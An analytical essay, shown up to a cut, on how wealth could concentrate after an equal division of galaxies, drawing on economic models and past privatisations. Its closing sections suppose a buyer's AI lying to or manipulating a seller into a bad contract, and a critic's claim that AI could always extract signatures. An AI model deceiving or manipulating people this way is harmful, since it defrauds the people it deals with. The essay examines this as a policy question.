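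*Yard-Sale exchange on networks* (Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel, 2012) found in simulations that when people in the yard-sale model trade only with a limited set of partners, wealth gathers with many separate owners instead of one. *Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution on Erdős-Rényi random networks* (2025) reports a proof that, in many such networks, two people who trade directly with each other cannot both stay wealthy. If distance keeps galaxies from trading with one another, chance might produce a dominant owner in each region and none over the whole. This would make people in other regions safer from each owner, but it wouldn't help those living under that owner.

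### Pooling the risk

Luck concentrates wealth in these models because people bear their risks alone. If everyone instead spreads their wealth evenly across 100 independent ventures, different ones for each person, the volatility of their wealth falls from 20% to 2%, and the richest 1% take 10,000 years instead of 100 to reach a 37% share. If everyone invests in the same fund, chance does not change their shares of total wealth, because a disaster that halves the fund's value halves everyone's wealth.

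Work in economics supports this. *Economic interactions and the distribution of wealth* (2009) finds that when households can fully diversify their investments but not their jobs, wealth follows a bell curve, in which fortunes many times the average are practically absent. Inequality rises as their investments become more concentrated and falls as taxes on capital increase. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Wealth in Heterogeneous-agent Models with Limited Heterogeneity*, Stachurski and Toda (2018) prove that if people live forever, save without risk and never change in patience, extreme fortunes are no more common than extreme incomes. In reality they are more common, so at least one of those conditions must fail, and riskless saving is a plausible candidate.

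Pooling works well, but much of what people own is hard to pool, which helps explain why they do not do more of it. Private businesses and family homes each made up more than a quarter of American household wealth in 2001. Fargione, Lehman and Polasky (2011) note in *Entrepreneurs, Chance, and the Deterministic Concentration of Wealth* that entrepreneurs keep more of their money in their own companies than economic models commonly assume. They often have good reason to, because investors are wary of a founder who has sold most of the company and has little left to lose.

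An enforcer could make pooling easier by upholding contracts and exposing fraud. Ventures run by AI might not need a founder with a large stake. The enforcer could also pool resources from the start by giving everyone a small share of every galaxy's output instead of two whole galaxies. Alaska's Native corporations already do something similar by sharing 70% of their timber and mineral revenue.

If ten billion people pooled their ownership in one fund with equal shares, the fund's managers could control everything while owning almost nothing. People with unusual values would also lose the chance to run a galaxy in their own way. Owners could avoid both problems by sharing income while keeping control of their own galaxies. However, each would then have less reason to make their galaxy productive, since most of the gain would go to others. Distance also limits such deals, because an owner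 whose galaxy fails might wait millions of years for a payment from another.

Even partial pooling would allow a much smaller levy by reducing volatility. To hold the richest 1% to a share of about 14%, the yearly levy must equal half the square of the volatility. That is 2% at a volatility of 20%, but only 0.02% at a volatility of 2%, and 0.00005% at a volatility of 0.1%. Over a long enough future, even the smallest levy would be worth charging, because without it a volatility of 0.1% a year would give the richest 1% about 80% of everything after ten million years.

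## Whether patience, skill and scale let some owners outgrow the rest

Pooling protects people from bad luck, but it does not stop one owner's holdings from growing faster than another's every year. Some owners may spend less of what they earn, invest better, or get higher returns because they have more to invest. Suppose everyone starts with equal holdings, and the holdings of one person in 1,000 grow one percentage point a year faster than everyone else's. After a century, this group still owns less than 0.3% of everything. It owns 13% after 500 years, half after about 690 years and 90% after about 910 years.

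The group owns half once each member is 999 times as rich as each person outside it, which takes

T = ln(999) / g

years, where g is the gap in growth rates (0.01 in this case). Logarithms rise slowly, so even a far smaller minority needs only a few times as long.

| Gap in yearly growth | Years until one person in 1,000 owns half | Years until one person in ten billion owns half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 6,900 | 23,000 |
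| 1 point | 690 | 2,300 |
| 5 points | 140 | 460 |

A steady gap in growth rates eventually matters more than luck, because its effect grows in proportion to time, while the effect of luck grows only with the square root of time. If wealth has a volatility of 10% a year, a gap of one percentage point a year outweighs a typical run of good or bad luck after 100 years. At a volatility of 20%, it takes 400 years.

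A levy whose proceeds are shared equally can limit the fast growers' holdings if it is larger than the gap in growth rates. With a 2% levy and a one-point gap, each fast grower ends up with about twice the average holding. With a 0.5% levy and the same gap, the group ends up with half of everything. In general, a levy smaller than the gap leaves the group with a fraction 1 − levy/gap of the total, similar to the leading owner's share of 1 − τ/ζ in the yard-sale model. The levy an enforcer needs therefore depends on how large these gaps are and whether they last for centuries.

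### Patience

Owners who care more about the future save more. Economists usually describe this with a rule for how fast a person's spending grows:

growth of spending = (interest rate − discount rate) / θ,

where θ measures how much the person dislikes uneven spending over time. If θ is 1 and the person has no wages, they spend a fraction of their wealth equal to their discount rate each year and reinvest the rest of their income. At an interest rate of 5%, an owner with a discount rate of 1% grows by 4% a year, and one with a discount rate of 2% grows by 3%. That is the one-point gap in the example above. If θ is 2 for both, the gap is half a point and the more patient group needs about 1,380 years to own half.

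Frank Ramsey suggested in 1928 that the most patient people would end up with all the capital. Becker (1980) derived this result formally in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*. As long as the interest rate is above the most patient household's discount rate, that household keeps saving, and the extra capital pushes the interest rate down until the two rates are equal. Every other household then has a discount rate above the interest rate, so it spends its remaining capital and lives on its wages, which it would not have in a fully automated economy.

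The result assumes that households live forever, can foresee the future, never become more or less patient, and cannot borrow against future wages. Constant patience is the most doubtful of these assumptions. If people become less patient as they get richer, for example, several households can keep some capital permanently. A patient founder may also have heirs who spend freely. Even an owner who lived forever, and so left nothing to heirs, would have to stay equally patient for many centuries.

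Nobody has cheated the less patient owners. In the example with discount rates of 1% and 2%, they spend more than the patient owners for the first 69 years. Dworkin could therefore let the patient owners keep their fortunes, though Rawls would still object to their power.

### Better judgement

Saving is not enough if an owner keeps making bad investments. "Market selection" is economists' term for the idea that trade moves wealth from people with inaccurate beliefs to people with accurate ones. Lawrence Blume and David Easley analysed it in 1992, and Alvaro Sandroni extended the work in 2000. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) gives a simple example in which traders bet on which of two events will happen.

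Suppose that each year is equally likely to be wet or dry. Priya knows this, but Tom thinks that 60% of years are wet. Each starts with $100 and every year spends all their money on two kinds of ticket, one that pays $1 if the year is wet and one that pays $1 if it is dry. Priya splits her money evenly, while Tom puts 60% of his on wet. The price of a ticket is the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, so at first a wet ticket costs 55 cents and a dry one 45 cents. If the first year is wet, Tom ends it with $109 and Priya with $91. But after one wet year and one dry year, in either order, Priya has 4% more than Tom.

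Over many years, Tom's wealth typically shrinks by about 2% a year relative to Priya's. If one person in 1,000 had Priya's beliefs and everyone else had Tom's, the well-informed minority would own half of everything after roughly 340 years. Blume and Easley show that such traders' shares of wealth change exactly as a careful statistician's confidence in their rival theories would. If all the traders are wrong, wealth goes to whoever is least wrong, and prices continue to reflect that person's mistake.

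Patience can make up for bad judgement. Tom's error costs him about two percentage points a year, so he will still outlast Priya if his discount rate is more than two points lower than hers. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) shows that when markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible event, only discount rates and beliefs determine who survives. Attitudes to risk don't matter, because people also choose how much to save. If everyone has to save the same fraction, attitudes to risk do matter, and those who invest closest to the Kelly rule come to own almost everything.

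Market selection can fail if markets are incomplete. Someone who wrongly expects a disaster but can't buy insurance may save so much as a precaution that they outgrow a better-informed neighbour. Market selection may also fail if total resources grow too quickly. So in an economy that doubles every few months, the people who do best could differ from those who do best in the example of Priya and Tom.

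When selection does work, it raises a problem for Nozick's view of voluntary trade. Priya and Tom both agree to their bets, but only because at least one of them is wrong. Blume, Cogley and colleagues (2015), in *A Case for Incomplete Markets*, call such agreement "spurious unanimity", a term from the philosopher Philippe Mongin. In one of their examples, one person thinks an event has a 60% chance of happening and another thinks 40%. They bet, so that the first gets 60% of the goods if it happens and the second gets 60% if it doesn't. If the real probability is between about 45% and 55%, both would be better off sharing equally. Blume and colleagues argue that borrowing limits or other restrictions on trade can therefore make people better off, judged by the true probabilities. But regulators don't know those probabilities either, although a superintelligent enforcer might have a better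 idea of them.

### Whether the rich really get higher returns

Norway's wealth tax produces unusually good records, which Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues (2020) used in *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* to estimate the returns of all Norwegian taxpayers from 2005 to 2015. A person at the 90th percentile of net worth earned an annual return 18 percentage points higher than a person at the 10th, or 10 points higher after tax.

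Such a gap would turn an equal division into an oligarchy within decades, but most of it comes from debt. People at the 10th percentile owe more than they own. Fagereng and colleagues calculate a person's return by subtracting interest payments from the income on their assets, then dividing by the value of those assets, so someone with $10,000 in the bank at 1% interest and $50,000 of debt at 4% has a return of −19%. Nobody would start out owing more than they own after an equal division. For financial wealth alone, which leaves out debt, housing and private businesses, the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles is only 1.6 percentage points.

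Some people also do better than others with similar wealth and similar investments. Differences in wealth, risk and other observable characteristics explain about a third of the variation in returns to net worth. Allowing for lasting differences between individuals raises the share to half. Some of these lasting differences appear to reflect skill. Better-educated people earn slightly more on the same balance even in government-insured bank deposits, which carry no risk, partly because they choose banks that pay more.

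Lasting differences between individuals' returns on financial wealth have a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points a year. If these differences followed a bell curve and lasted forever, and everyone saved the same fraction, the richest 1% would own half of all wealth after about 180 years. In practice, owners die, and a talented investor's children usually earn returns much closer to average, since the correlation between the lasting part of parents' and children's returns to net worth is only about 0.08. Owners who lived forever would not lose their advantage this way.

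In *Rich Pickings?*, Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020) reached a different conclusion about skill. They had records of nearly everything that Swedish residents owned and owed from 2000 to 2007, down to individual bank accounts and properties. They estimated the return each household could expect from the risks it took, rather than averaging a few years of actual returns. The richest 0.01% could expect to earn 8.3 percentage points a year more than a safe investment, compared with 4.5 to 5 points for households between the 30th and 90th percentiles.

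Bach and colleagues attribute the higher returns of the rich mainly to greater exposure to risks that affect the whole market, and found no sign that the rich were better at picking investments. Richer American foundations also earned more over 28 years, and their exposure to the stock market explained the difference. There is evidence from Swedish twins that wealth itself raises expected returns. Twins tend to have similar expected returns, but the richer twin's is higher, by as much as the same difference in wealth would predict in the population as a whole.

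The two groups measured private companies differently, which accounts for part of their disagreement. Norwegians also hold fewer shares and investment funds than Swedes. From 1995 to 2018, these were worth 7.6% of GDP in Norway and 34.3% in Sweden, so market risk explains less of the variation in Norwegian returns.

The Swedish advantage is also smaller than it looks for a typical rich family. Households in the top 0.01% face a volatility of 27.5% a year from risks specific to their own investments, mainly private companies. By the formula for luck, this reduces the typical family's wealth growth by about 3.8 percentage points a year, which cancels the whole advantage over the middle of the distribution. Rich families' combined wealth still grows faster because a few do extremely well. The enforcer could remove most of a gap that comes from risk by giving everyone the same broad mix of investments,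 but closing a gap that comes from skill would require better advice for everyone else.

### Whether AI would freeze the distribution or stretch it

Advanced AI might provide that advice. Astral Codex Ten discusses an argument that AI would freeze the distribution of wealth. Everyone would earn the same return because their AI investment advisers would be equally good, and human entrepreneurs could no longer make new fortunes. The argument is usually a warning that the rich would stay rich, but after an equal division it would be reassuring, because everyone would stay equally wealthy.

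Even with equal returns, wealth grows at different rates if some people spend more than others. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Stanford economist Philip Trammell and podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expect inequality to keep growing even if the best AI advisers make every investment decision. They argue that the economist Thomas Piketty, who thought that wealth tends to concentrate without limit, was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

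In the past, owners could gain only so much by accumulating capital because they needed workers to use it. A third hammer adds little for someone with two hands, so more capital meant lower returns for its owners and higher wages for workers. Albrecht notes in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that most estimates show firms cannot easily replace labour with capital. But if robots can do all the work, additional robots remain useful, and nearly all income goes to their owners. People who save more then get further ahead of the rest, because wages no longer help small owners catch up.

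Trammell and Patel also expect larger investors to keep earning higher returns than smaller ones, partly because good advice costs money. Suppose a $1 million analysis raises an owner's return by one percentage point. The analysis is worth buying for someone with $1 billion, who gains $10 million a year, but not for someone with $50 million, who gains $500,000. Giving everyone equally good AI would not change this if larger investors can buy more of its time. Large investors can also buy into private companies that are closed to small investors. These companies' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in recent years.

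After an equal division, nobody would have the advantage of scale at first. Once patience or luck had made some holdings larger, their size would make them grow faster still. Small owners could respond by pooling their money, and AI may make pooling cheaper or private companies easier to value. Trammell and Patel think this could narrow the gap but doubt that it would close it. They conclude that if larger investments always earn more, even a flat tax on consumption with equal payouts would only delay complete concentration. To prevent it, the tax burden would have to rise with wealth.

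They also suggest requiring people to spend a minimum share of their wealth, as American foundations must. This would directly limit the advantage patient owners get from saving, but someone who owned a galaxy might have to burn fuel just to meet the requirement.

Critics question how long any owner could keep outgrowing the rest. One reader objected that Trammell and Patel treat preferences as fixed, although culture shapes them. The objection is strong because their forecast depends on the same people remaining patient for 690 years. Trammell and Patel partly answer it by expecting owners to make binding commitments, for example through trusts that prevent heirs from spending quickly or AI agents that keep to an investment policy. A single owner who did this successfully could cause the problem.

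Having children could also break up fortunes. If a family doubles in size every 30 years and divides its wealth equally, wealth per person grows about 2.3 points a year more slowly, which more than cancels a one-point advantage. But Astral Codex Ten points out that some plutocrats would not divide their fortunes, and these are the ones to worry about. Trammell and Patel add that if governments permanently capped the ratio between the highest income and the median, the future could instead belong to the people with the most children.

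Whole societies can also grow at different rates. In a March 2026 Forethought interview, *Will automation cause runaway inequality*, Trammell considers whether autocracies could outgrow democracies after full automation. A government that forced its people to save could give them a lasting advantage over neighbours who spent more, even if everyone in both places began with the same share.

### When growth has to end

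Exponential growth cannot continue forever with finite resources. The sun gives off about 20 trillion times as much power as humanity uses today. If energy use grew by 2% a year, it would match the sun's output in about 1,500 years, and at 30% a year in about 120. Other stars could provide more, but only as fast as spacecraft could reach them. If matter were spread evenly, the resources within reach would grow with the cube of time, so after 1,000 years of expansion they would grow by at most 0.3% a year.

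If growth ends early, patient owners can pull only so far ahead by reinvesting. Suppose one person in 1,000 reinvests nearly all their income until their holdings grow 20-trillion-fold, while everyone else earns the same return but reinvests less.

| Share of income others reinvest | How many times richer the patient owners become | Patient owners' share of everything |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21 | 2% |
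| 80% | 450 | 31% |
| 70% | 9,700 | 91% |

These figures depend on how much the economy grows in total and how differently people save while it grows. They are the same whether the growth takes a century or a millennium, so a faster economy doesn't give people more protection by reaching its limits sooner.

Once growth ends, the original shares become much more valuable. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources earn about 5% of all income today, but expect that share to approach 100% if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories. Someone who owned sunlight but no machines might receive only a small part of total income early on, but the same sunlight could later be worth far more than the machines. For example, patient owners might hold 90% of the machines while everyone still has an equal share of the sunlight. If sunlight earns 95% of all income and machines earn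 the other 5%, the patient owners' machines bring them only 4.5% of the total.

This outcome requires people to keep their shares until then. If they can sell, patient owners can use their profits from machines to buy up the sunlight while it is still cheap. A ban on permanent sales might therefore have little effect on inequality during the period of growth but a very large effect afterwards.

In an economy of fixed size, an owner can no longer get ahead simply by building more machines. If the resource is a steady flow, such as sunlight, one person can gain a larger share only if someone else gives up part of theirs. Anyone who spends only the income from their share can keep that share for as long as the flow lasts.

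Stored fuel is different, because using it reduces the stock. If one person in 1,000 burns 1% of their remaining fuel each year and everyone else burns 2%, the slower users will own half of what is left after 690 years, even if nobody trades. By then, only about two-millionths of the original fuel will remain, and each faster user will have a millionth of their share left. If that share was a galaxy's worth of energy, the remainder could still power a mind like ours for some 10^40 years.

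## Whether people would sell their shares cheaply, and what past divisions show

Patient owners can buy up sunlight or galaxies only if other people are willing to sell. Governments have several times handed out property in equal or nearly equal shares, and these cases give some evidence about what people do with it. Sometimes control passed to a few people within two years. Cheap sales were one cause, but people also lost control of property they never sold.

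### Russian vouchers

Russia began handing out privatisation vouchers in October 1992. According to The Irish Times' *Why privatisation is still a dirty word to Russians*, about 144 million people received one. Each had a face value of about $25 and expired in July 1994. Owners could exchange a voucher for shares in a state company, hand it to an investment fund or sell it for cash. Consumer prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, which wiped out most people's savings, so many wanted the cash.

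*The Voucher a Compromise That Worked*, in The Moscow Times, reports that more than 42 million vouchers were sold on Russia's main exchange, though some may have been sold more than once. The price a seller got depended a good deal on the date. In late March 1994 a voucher sold for nearly 50,000 roubles, or about $29. By 1 June it sold for 20,000, or about $10. A week later the price rose by nearly 16,000 roubles in one day because the mayor of Moscow had changed his mind in a dispute with the privatisation agency.

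Sellers got little partly because Russian shares in general were cheap. In October 1995 the whole stock market was worth about $19 billion, or $130 for each person who had received a voucher. Figures in Treisman's *"Loans for Shares" Revisited* (2010) imply that a broad basket of Russian shares bought the following month would have grown about 35-fold by May 2008. But buyers took a real risk, and a pensioner who preferred $10 in cash was judging it much as George Soros did. Soros, one of the world's best-known investors, refused to put $10–15 million into a stake in the oil company Sibneft, reportedly because he was sure that the Communists would win the 1996 election and cancel the sale.

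*Voucher Privatization Funds in the Russian Federation* reports that about 500 investment funds gathered 23.2% of all vouchers, and that the five largest held over a quarter of the funds' vouchers. Yet the funds' stake in the privatised companies was only roughly 6%, about a quarter of their share of the vouchers.

The main reason is that most of the property was never part of the equal division. As The Moscow Times explained in *Vouchers Reflect Schism Over Privatization*, the workers and managers of a company could usually take 25% of it free, or buy 51% for 1.7 times its estimated book value. Typically only 29% went to the voucher auctions, and the state held the rest or sold it later. *Voucher privatization*, an article by three economists who helped design the programme, argues that politics largely dictated such details.

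The programme was also very fast. Privatised companies employed more than 20% of industrial workers by September 1993 (Boycko, Shleifer and Vishny, 1993, *Privatizing Russia*) and over 60% by mid-1994 (The Moscow Times, *Praise for the Voucher*). People had to decide what to do with their vouchers long before anyone could tell which companies would survive.

### Where the oligarchs' fortunes came from

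In one common account, ordinary Russians sold their vouchers for very little, and a few businessmen bought them up and built large business holdings. Others blame the concentration of ownership on a later scheme called loans for shares. In 1995 the government pledged stakes in 12 large companies to selected businessmen in return for about $800 million in loans. It didn't repay the loans, and the lenders auctioned the stakes, usually buying them themselves. The first auction was held in a remote Siberian town whose airport was closed that day, and the company's own pension fund won.

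Treisman agrees that the auctions looked corrupt but finds them too small to explain Russia's inequality. The auctioned stakes made up 8–10% of the stock market's value in 1995 and about 7% in 2005, so this finding does not depend on the very low share prices of 1995. Only eight of the 87 Russian billionaires *Forbes* counted in 2008 had taken part in the scheme.

The Soviet-era managers who already ran the companies gained more than the famous oligarchs did. Based on 1995 share prices, three oligarchs paid a combined $185 million less than their stakes in Yukos, Sibneft and Norilsk Nickel were worth. The managers of Lukoil and Surgutneftegaz paid $542 million less than the value of the stakes they bought in their own companies.

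Managers also profited from the vouchers. The government exchanged 59% of the gas monopoly Gazprom for vouchers. That stake was worth about $2.5 billion in 1995, more than all the loans-for-shares stakes together, and at least $1 billion of it went to managers and workers. A tenth of the company's shares went to Gazprom itself, which later sold them very cheaply to firms owned largely by relatives and associates of its executives. The whole company was worth $4.3 billion in 1995 and $307 billion in 2008.

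Treisman draws partly on earlier work with Andrei Shleifer, who advised the Russian government on privatisation and had a reason to defend it. But the share prices are public, and the conclusion is unfavourable to the voucher programme. The evidence suggests that vouchers helped to concentrate ownership, mainly because managers controlled the companies and many of the auctions. A ban on selling vouchers would have made it harder for managers to collect them, but would have left the managers in charge and with first claim on the shares.

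Concentration may have made the companies more productive. From 1999 to 2003, oil output rose by 62% at the companies that oligarchs had acquired through loans for shares, by 46% at the two that Soviet-era managers ran, and by 15% at three that the state still owned. This is evidence that companies do better under private owners than under the state. It does not show that they do better under large owners than under many small ones, because none of these companies had widely dispersed ownership.

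### Czech coupons

In Czechoslovakia, people lost control of their property without selling it. In 1992 any adult could pay about a week's wages for a book of coupons and use them to bid for shares in 1,491 companies. Few people were interested until investment funds began to advertise. The best known was Harvard Capital and Consulting, which had no connection with the university. Its founder, Viktor Kožený, promised that anyone who handed over their coupons could cash out after a year for at least ten times what the book had cost. About 8.5 million people took part, and the funds ended up with roughly 70% of the coupons.

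The people who had handed over coupons now owned shares in a fund, whose managers voted on their behalf. Many managers used this position to move assets out of the companies, a practice Czechs called tunnelling. In 2000, the economist Simon Johnson and three co-authors adopted the word for any transfer of assets or profits out of a company that benefits those who control it.

It was tempting because a manager could gain far more than they lost. If a manager owns 2% of a fund that owns 20% of a factory, the manager's interest in the factory is 0.4%. If the factory then sells a machine worth $1 million to the manager's private firm for $500,000, the firm gains $500,000 and the manager's stake in the factory loses $2,000. The other owners bear almost the whole loss, and most of them own too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile.

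A Czech court eventually convicted Kožený in his absence. But Johnson and his co-authors described cases in Western Europe in which judges allowed such transfers because they had a plausible business purpose. An enforcer that stopped only theft and fraud would have to decide whether selling a machine at half price counts as either.

### Native American allotment

The United States began dividing most Native American reservations in 1887. Under the General Allotment Act, the head of a household typically received 160 acres and a single adult 80. The government held each plot in trust for 25 years, during which the owner could use the land but not sell it.

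Native Americans held 138 million acres in 1887 and 48 million in 1934, when the allotment policy ended. Most of the 90 million acres they lost had never belonged to individuals. The Indian Land Tenure Foundation's *Land Tenure History* attributes 60 million acres of the loss to "surplus" land. The government took this land from the tribes after marking out individual plots, then transferred it to settlers and companies. FEMA's *Allotment and Attempted Assimilation Period (1871-1928)* also attributes most of the loss to surplus land. Because the government that ran the division expropriated this land, its loss isn't evidence of how readily people sell.

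Individual owners lost a further 27 million acres after Congress loosened the restrictions on their plots. By a common estimate, this was about two thirds of all the land that individuals had received. It brings the total loss to 87 million acres, close to the 86 million in the National Library of Medicine's *U.S. subdivides reservation land; sells off surplus*. A law of 1902 let heirs sell land they had inherited. The Burke Act of 1906 let the government end the trust early and give full title to anyone it judged "competent". The owner could then sell or mortgage the land but also had to pay tax on it.

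*I Didn't Know That a Patent Was a Dangerous Thing* (McMillen 2025) reports that by 1908 the government found that 60% of those who had received full title had already lost their land. (A "patent" here is a document that grants title.) Most of these early owners had applied for their titles, and some presumably did so because they wanted to sell. *The Effect of Land Allotment on Native American Households* (Dippel and Frye 2019) also finds signs that many people sold once they could.

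But between 1906 and 1920 officials forced about 10,000 of some 32,000 titles on people who had not agreed to them. On the Omaha reservation in Nebraska, a commission that sympathised with local white buyers gave titles to people who had protested or could not read or speak English. McMillen writes that the Omaha lost 95% of their land. A Kiowa woman named Tsomah swore in 1928 that she had not wanted her title. She had no money for the tax on her land, owed other debts and saw no choice but to sell. Others mortgaged their land to pay the tax and then lost it to the lender.

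Many owners got less for their land than it was worth. At the Otoe agency, a clerk and the superintendent worked with a land dealer to get two dozen people to apply for titles, vouched for their competence and charged them for the paperwork. In 1923 a federal appeals court ruled that the government could not take away an owner's tax exemption without the owner's consent. The Indian Office then treated anyone who had accepted a title and sold or mortgaged the land as having consented, so the ruling helped few of those who had already lost their land.

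In 1934, Congress made the trust permanent for the plots still held in it. Evidence from these plots shows that a lasting ban on sales can reduce both farming and land value. Dippel, Frye and Leonard (2020), in *Property Rights without Transfer Rights*, used satellite images to compare trust plots with plots under full title in the same neighbourhood. The share of land under cultivation was four percentage points lower on the trust plots. They estimate that full title would add between $973 and $4,765 to the value of an acre, depending on nearby land prices.

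One reason is that banks will not lend against land they cannot seize. Another is that farmers have more trouble combining trust plots into larger farms. A third is that heirs receive claims on the whole plot instead of separate pieces of it. If an owner leaves a plot to four children, and each heir does the same, 64 people share it after three generations and any of them can obstruct the others. Land that tribes own in common gets more use than individual trust plots, so part of the loss probably comes from splitting ownership among heirs. An enforcer could avoid this by requiring each share to pass whole to one person.

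The estimate also doesn't show who would have gained from the extra value. Plots under full title are more productive, but the families who first received them often no longer own them.

### Georgia's land lotteries

Georgia gave away almost three quarters of its territory in eight lotteries in the first third of the nineteenth century, after driving out the Creek and Cherokee who lived there. White men who had lived in the state long enough could enter, as could widows and orphans. Officials drew names from one barrel and slips from another. Some slips named a parcel and the rest were blank. Parcels within a lottery zone were all the same size, which ranged from 40 to 490 acres depending on the zone. Winners could sell at once without ever seeing their land.

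Bleakley and Ferrie (2012), in *Land Openings on the Georgia Frontier and the Coase Theorem*, tested how long the original parcel sizes affected farm size. They compared zones with different parcel sizes, and Georgia with nearby land in other states that had not used lotteries. For 50 to 80 years, average farm size matched the original parcel size almost exactly. The effect then faded and took 150 years to disappear. One district of Thomas County straddled a zone of 490-acre parcels and a zone of 250-acre parcels. About four in ten parcels on each side were still their original size 34 years after the lottery.

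Farms stayed the wrong size because neighbours had to cooperate to resize them. A farmer who wanted 300 acres in a zone of 200-acre parcels needed half of the parcel next door, and the neighbour then had to find more land or make do with less. Bleakley and Ferrie estimate that the wrong farm sizes still lowered land values by about 20% in 1880.

Ownership could still have become unequal, because a planter could own ten ordinary parcels in ten counties without making any farm larger. Weiman (1991), in *Peopling the Land by Lottery?*, studied western Georgia in the 1820s and found that large slaveholders bought up prime cotton land, often before they moved there, and pushed small farmers onto poorer soil. Weiman blames the lottery itself, because it created a land market to which the wealthy had better access. Farm boundaries in Georgia changed over generations, but rich buyers acquired the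 best land within a few years.

### What made owners sell quickly

The allotment records offer the best comparison, because people on the same reservations held land under different rules. Plots held in trust mostly stayed in their owners' families, while those under full title were often lost within a few years. The people who received titles early were not a random sample, but those who had not asked for titles lost land too, which suggests that the restriction on sales explains much of the difference. Alaska Native stock, which also came with limits on sale, has stayed with its owners, and this fits the same explanation.

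Tsomah's case shows how a tax can force a sale. A levy on galaxies could do the same if owners had to pay it in money, since a galaxy might yield no income for millions of years. Tsomah's taxes, however, went to the local government. If the enforcer distributes the proceeds of a levy equally, an owner with an average holding gets back as much as they pay and has no need to sell. Owners could still be forced to sell if the enforcer valued galaxies too highly or made the payouts late.

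Most people would probably not need to sell a galaxy to buy food, because even the poorest would be rich by present standards. But the Czechs who gave their coupons to Kožený were not destitute either. They did not know what the companies were worth and could not easily find out, and he offered to decide for them. Owners of galaxies would be in a similar position, though they could get better advice.

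Buyers in all these cases were better organised than sellers. Slaveholders could buy land before settling on it, and Russian managers knew more about their companies than anyone else did. Competition among buyers would raise the price sellers get, but it would not keep ownership dispersed, because the sellers would still give up their shares.

Georgia's unchanging farm boundaries are a poor guide to how quickly claims on galaxies would change hands, because someone who wants a thousand galaxies does not need them to be next to each other. The claims would trade more like vouchers, millions of which can change hands in a few months. Unlike the vouchers, which expired within two years, the claims could easily be made permanent, so owners could wait to sell until they knew more.

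### What a galaxy might sell for

The earlier price of $25,000 per galaxy is close to an upper limit, because it assumes that all the galaxies within reach are together worth as much as everything people own today. If buyers could spend only the roughly $260 trillion people hold in investable assets, a galaxy would cost about $13,000.

The lower limit is harder to estimate. One estimate is about $250, or 1% of the upper figure, on the argument that if galaxies sold for less, whoever held power a thousand years later would see the sales as plainly unfair and cancel them. But this assumes that somebody could cancel them. If an enforcer upheld every sale forever, the price could fall further without putting the buyers' titles at risk. A dependable enforcer might also raise the price, because buyers would pay more for a title they could trust, and Soros's refusal shows how much the fear of cancellation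 can deter them.

The objection that there isn't enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority of owners depends on the price. Suppose the world's billionaires have $20 trillion between them to spend on the 20 billion galaxies within reach.

| Price per galaxy | Cost of all the galaxies | Fraction that billionaires could buy |
|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $500 trillion | 4% |
| $5,000 | $100 trillion | 20% |
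| $1,000 | $20 trillion | All |
| $250 | $5 trillion | All, with $15 trillion left over |

The objection holds at the top of the range but not at the bottom. Even at the top, it is less reassuring than it looks, because buyers do not have to pay every owner the same price and can start with the people who care least about distant galaxies. If owners of 60% of the galaxies would accept $500 per galaxy and everyone else refused to sell at any price, buyers could get 12 billion galaxies for $6 trillion. Competition might push the price up to about $1,700, which would use up all the buyers' money. The sellers would then receive more than three times as much, but the same 60% of the galaxies would change hands.

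Buyers may not be limited to today's money either. In an economy that doubled every year, $20 trillion would become $500 trillion in less than five years. Owners who still had their galaxies would then ask for much more, so people who sold in the first year would lose most. Russians who sold in 1994 lost out in a similar way, but the gap between early and later prices could be far larger here.

How many people would sell is uncertain. Someone who wants only a comfortable life on Earth may gladly sell two galaxies for $500 without being deceived. Others may keep theirs because they expect the price to rise or want to live for a very long time. The share of people who do not care about owning galaxies is therefore at least as important as the average price, and it could change as people learn what a galaxy can be used for.

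Owners who refuse to sell may still let a fund manage their claims, as most Czechs did. Few people would know how to run a galaxy, so a handful of AI-run funds might gain control of most galaxies by offering to manage them for almost no fee.

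## Fraud, manipulation and unequal AI advisers

Owners who sell their galaxies or let a fund manage them have to sign a contract, and the other party may have a much more capable AI. An enforcer that upholds voluntary agreements therefore needs a way to tell whether an owner has really agreed.

### One contract, three ways to get it signed

Even without threats, a buyer can get a seller to sign a bad contract by lying, manipulating them or knowing more about the future. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which gives people facts and sound reasons to weigh, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens their ability to reason. It treats deception, or deliberately causing false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation.

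Suppose Elena signs a contract to sell her two galaxies for $1,000. In one version, the buyer's AI has falsely told her that both galaxies contain mostly dead stars. In a second, everything the AI says is true, but it has spent months becoming her friend. Because she hates missing out, it makes the offer late at night with a midnight deadline. In a third, the AI neither lies nor pressures her, but it forecasts that each galaxy will sell for $25,000 in five years, while Elena thinks the price will stay at $500.

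The signed contract is the same in each case. A rule against fraud covers the lie, but the friendship is harder to judge, because salespeople have always befriended customers and set deadlines. Courts have often allowed buyers to profit from knowing more than sellers. In 1815, a New Orleans merchant bought tobacco after learning, before the seller did, that the war with Britain was over. The price soon rose by 30–50%. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), the US Supreme Court held that the buyer had no duty to volunteer the news, although he could not mislead the seller. Such advantages used to be occasional, but a buyer with a better AI might have one in every deal.

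### Whether an AI could always get a signature

The critic who blamed hopes of owning galaxies on a lack of imagination also argues that legal ownership would not protect people. Even an AI that nominally respected property, the critic says, could find a legally binding way to get people to sign everything away, because humans would be far too stupid to trade with it as equals.

A buyer needs to succeed only once. If each weekly offer has a 1% chance of persuading Elena to sell, the chance that she sells is 41% within a year and 99.5% within ten. These figures exaggerate the danger, since someone who has refused a hundred offers is probably harder to persuade. But an owner who lives for thousands of years will receive a great many offers.

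The argument depends, however, on the law accepting whatever an AI can get people to sign. If the enforcer does not recognise any sale of a locked share, no signature can transfer it. If it recognises only sales that meet certain conditions, the buyer's AI has to get the sale past an enforcer that may be more capable. The argument is therefore strong against a rule that treats every signature as final. It is also strong if the enforcer wants the property for itself, but then no rule about consent would help.

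### How far AI can change people's minds

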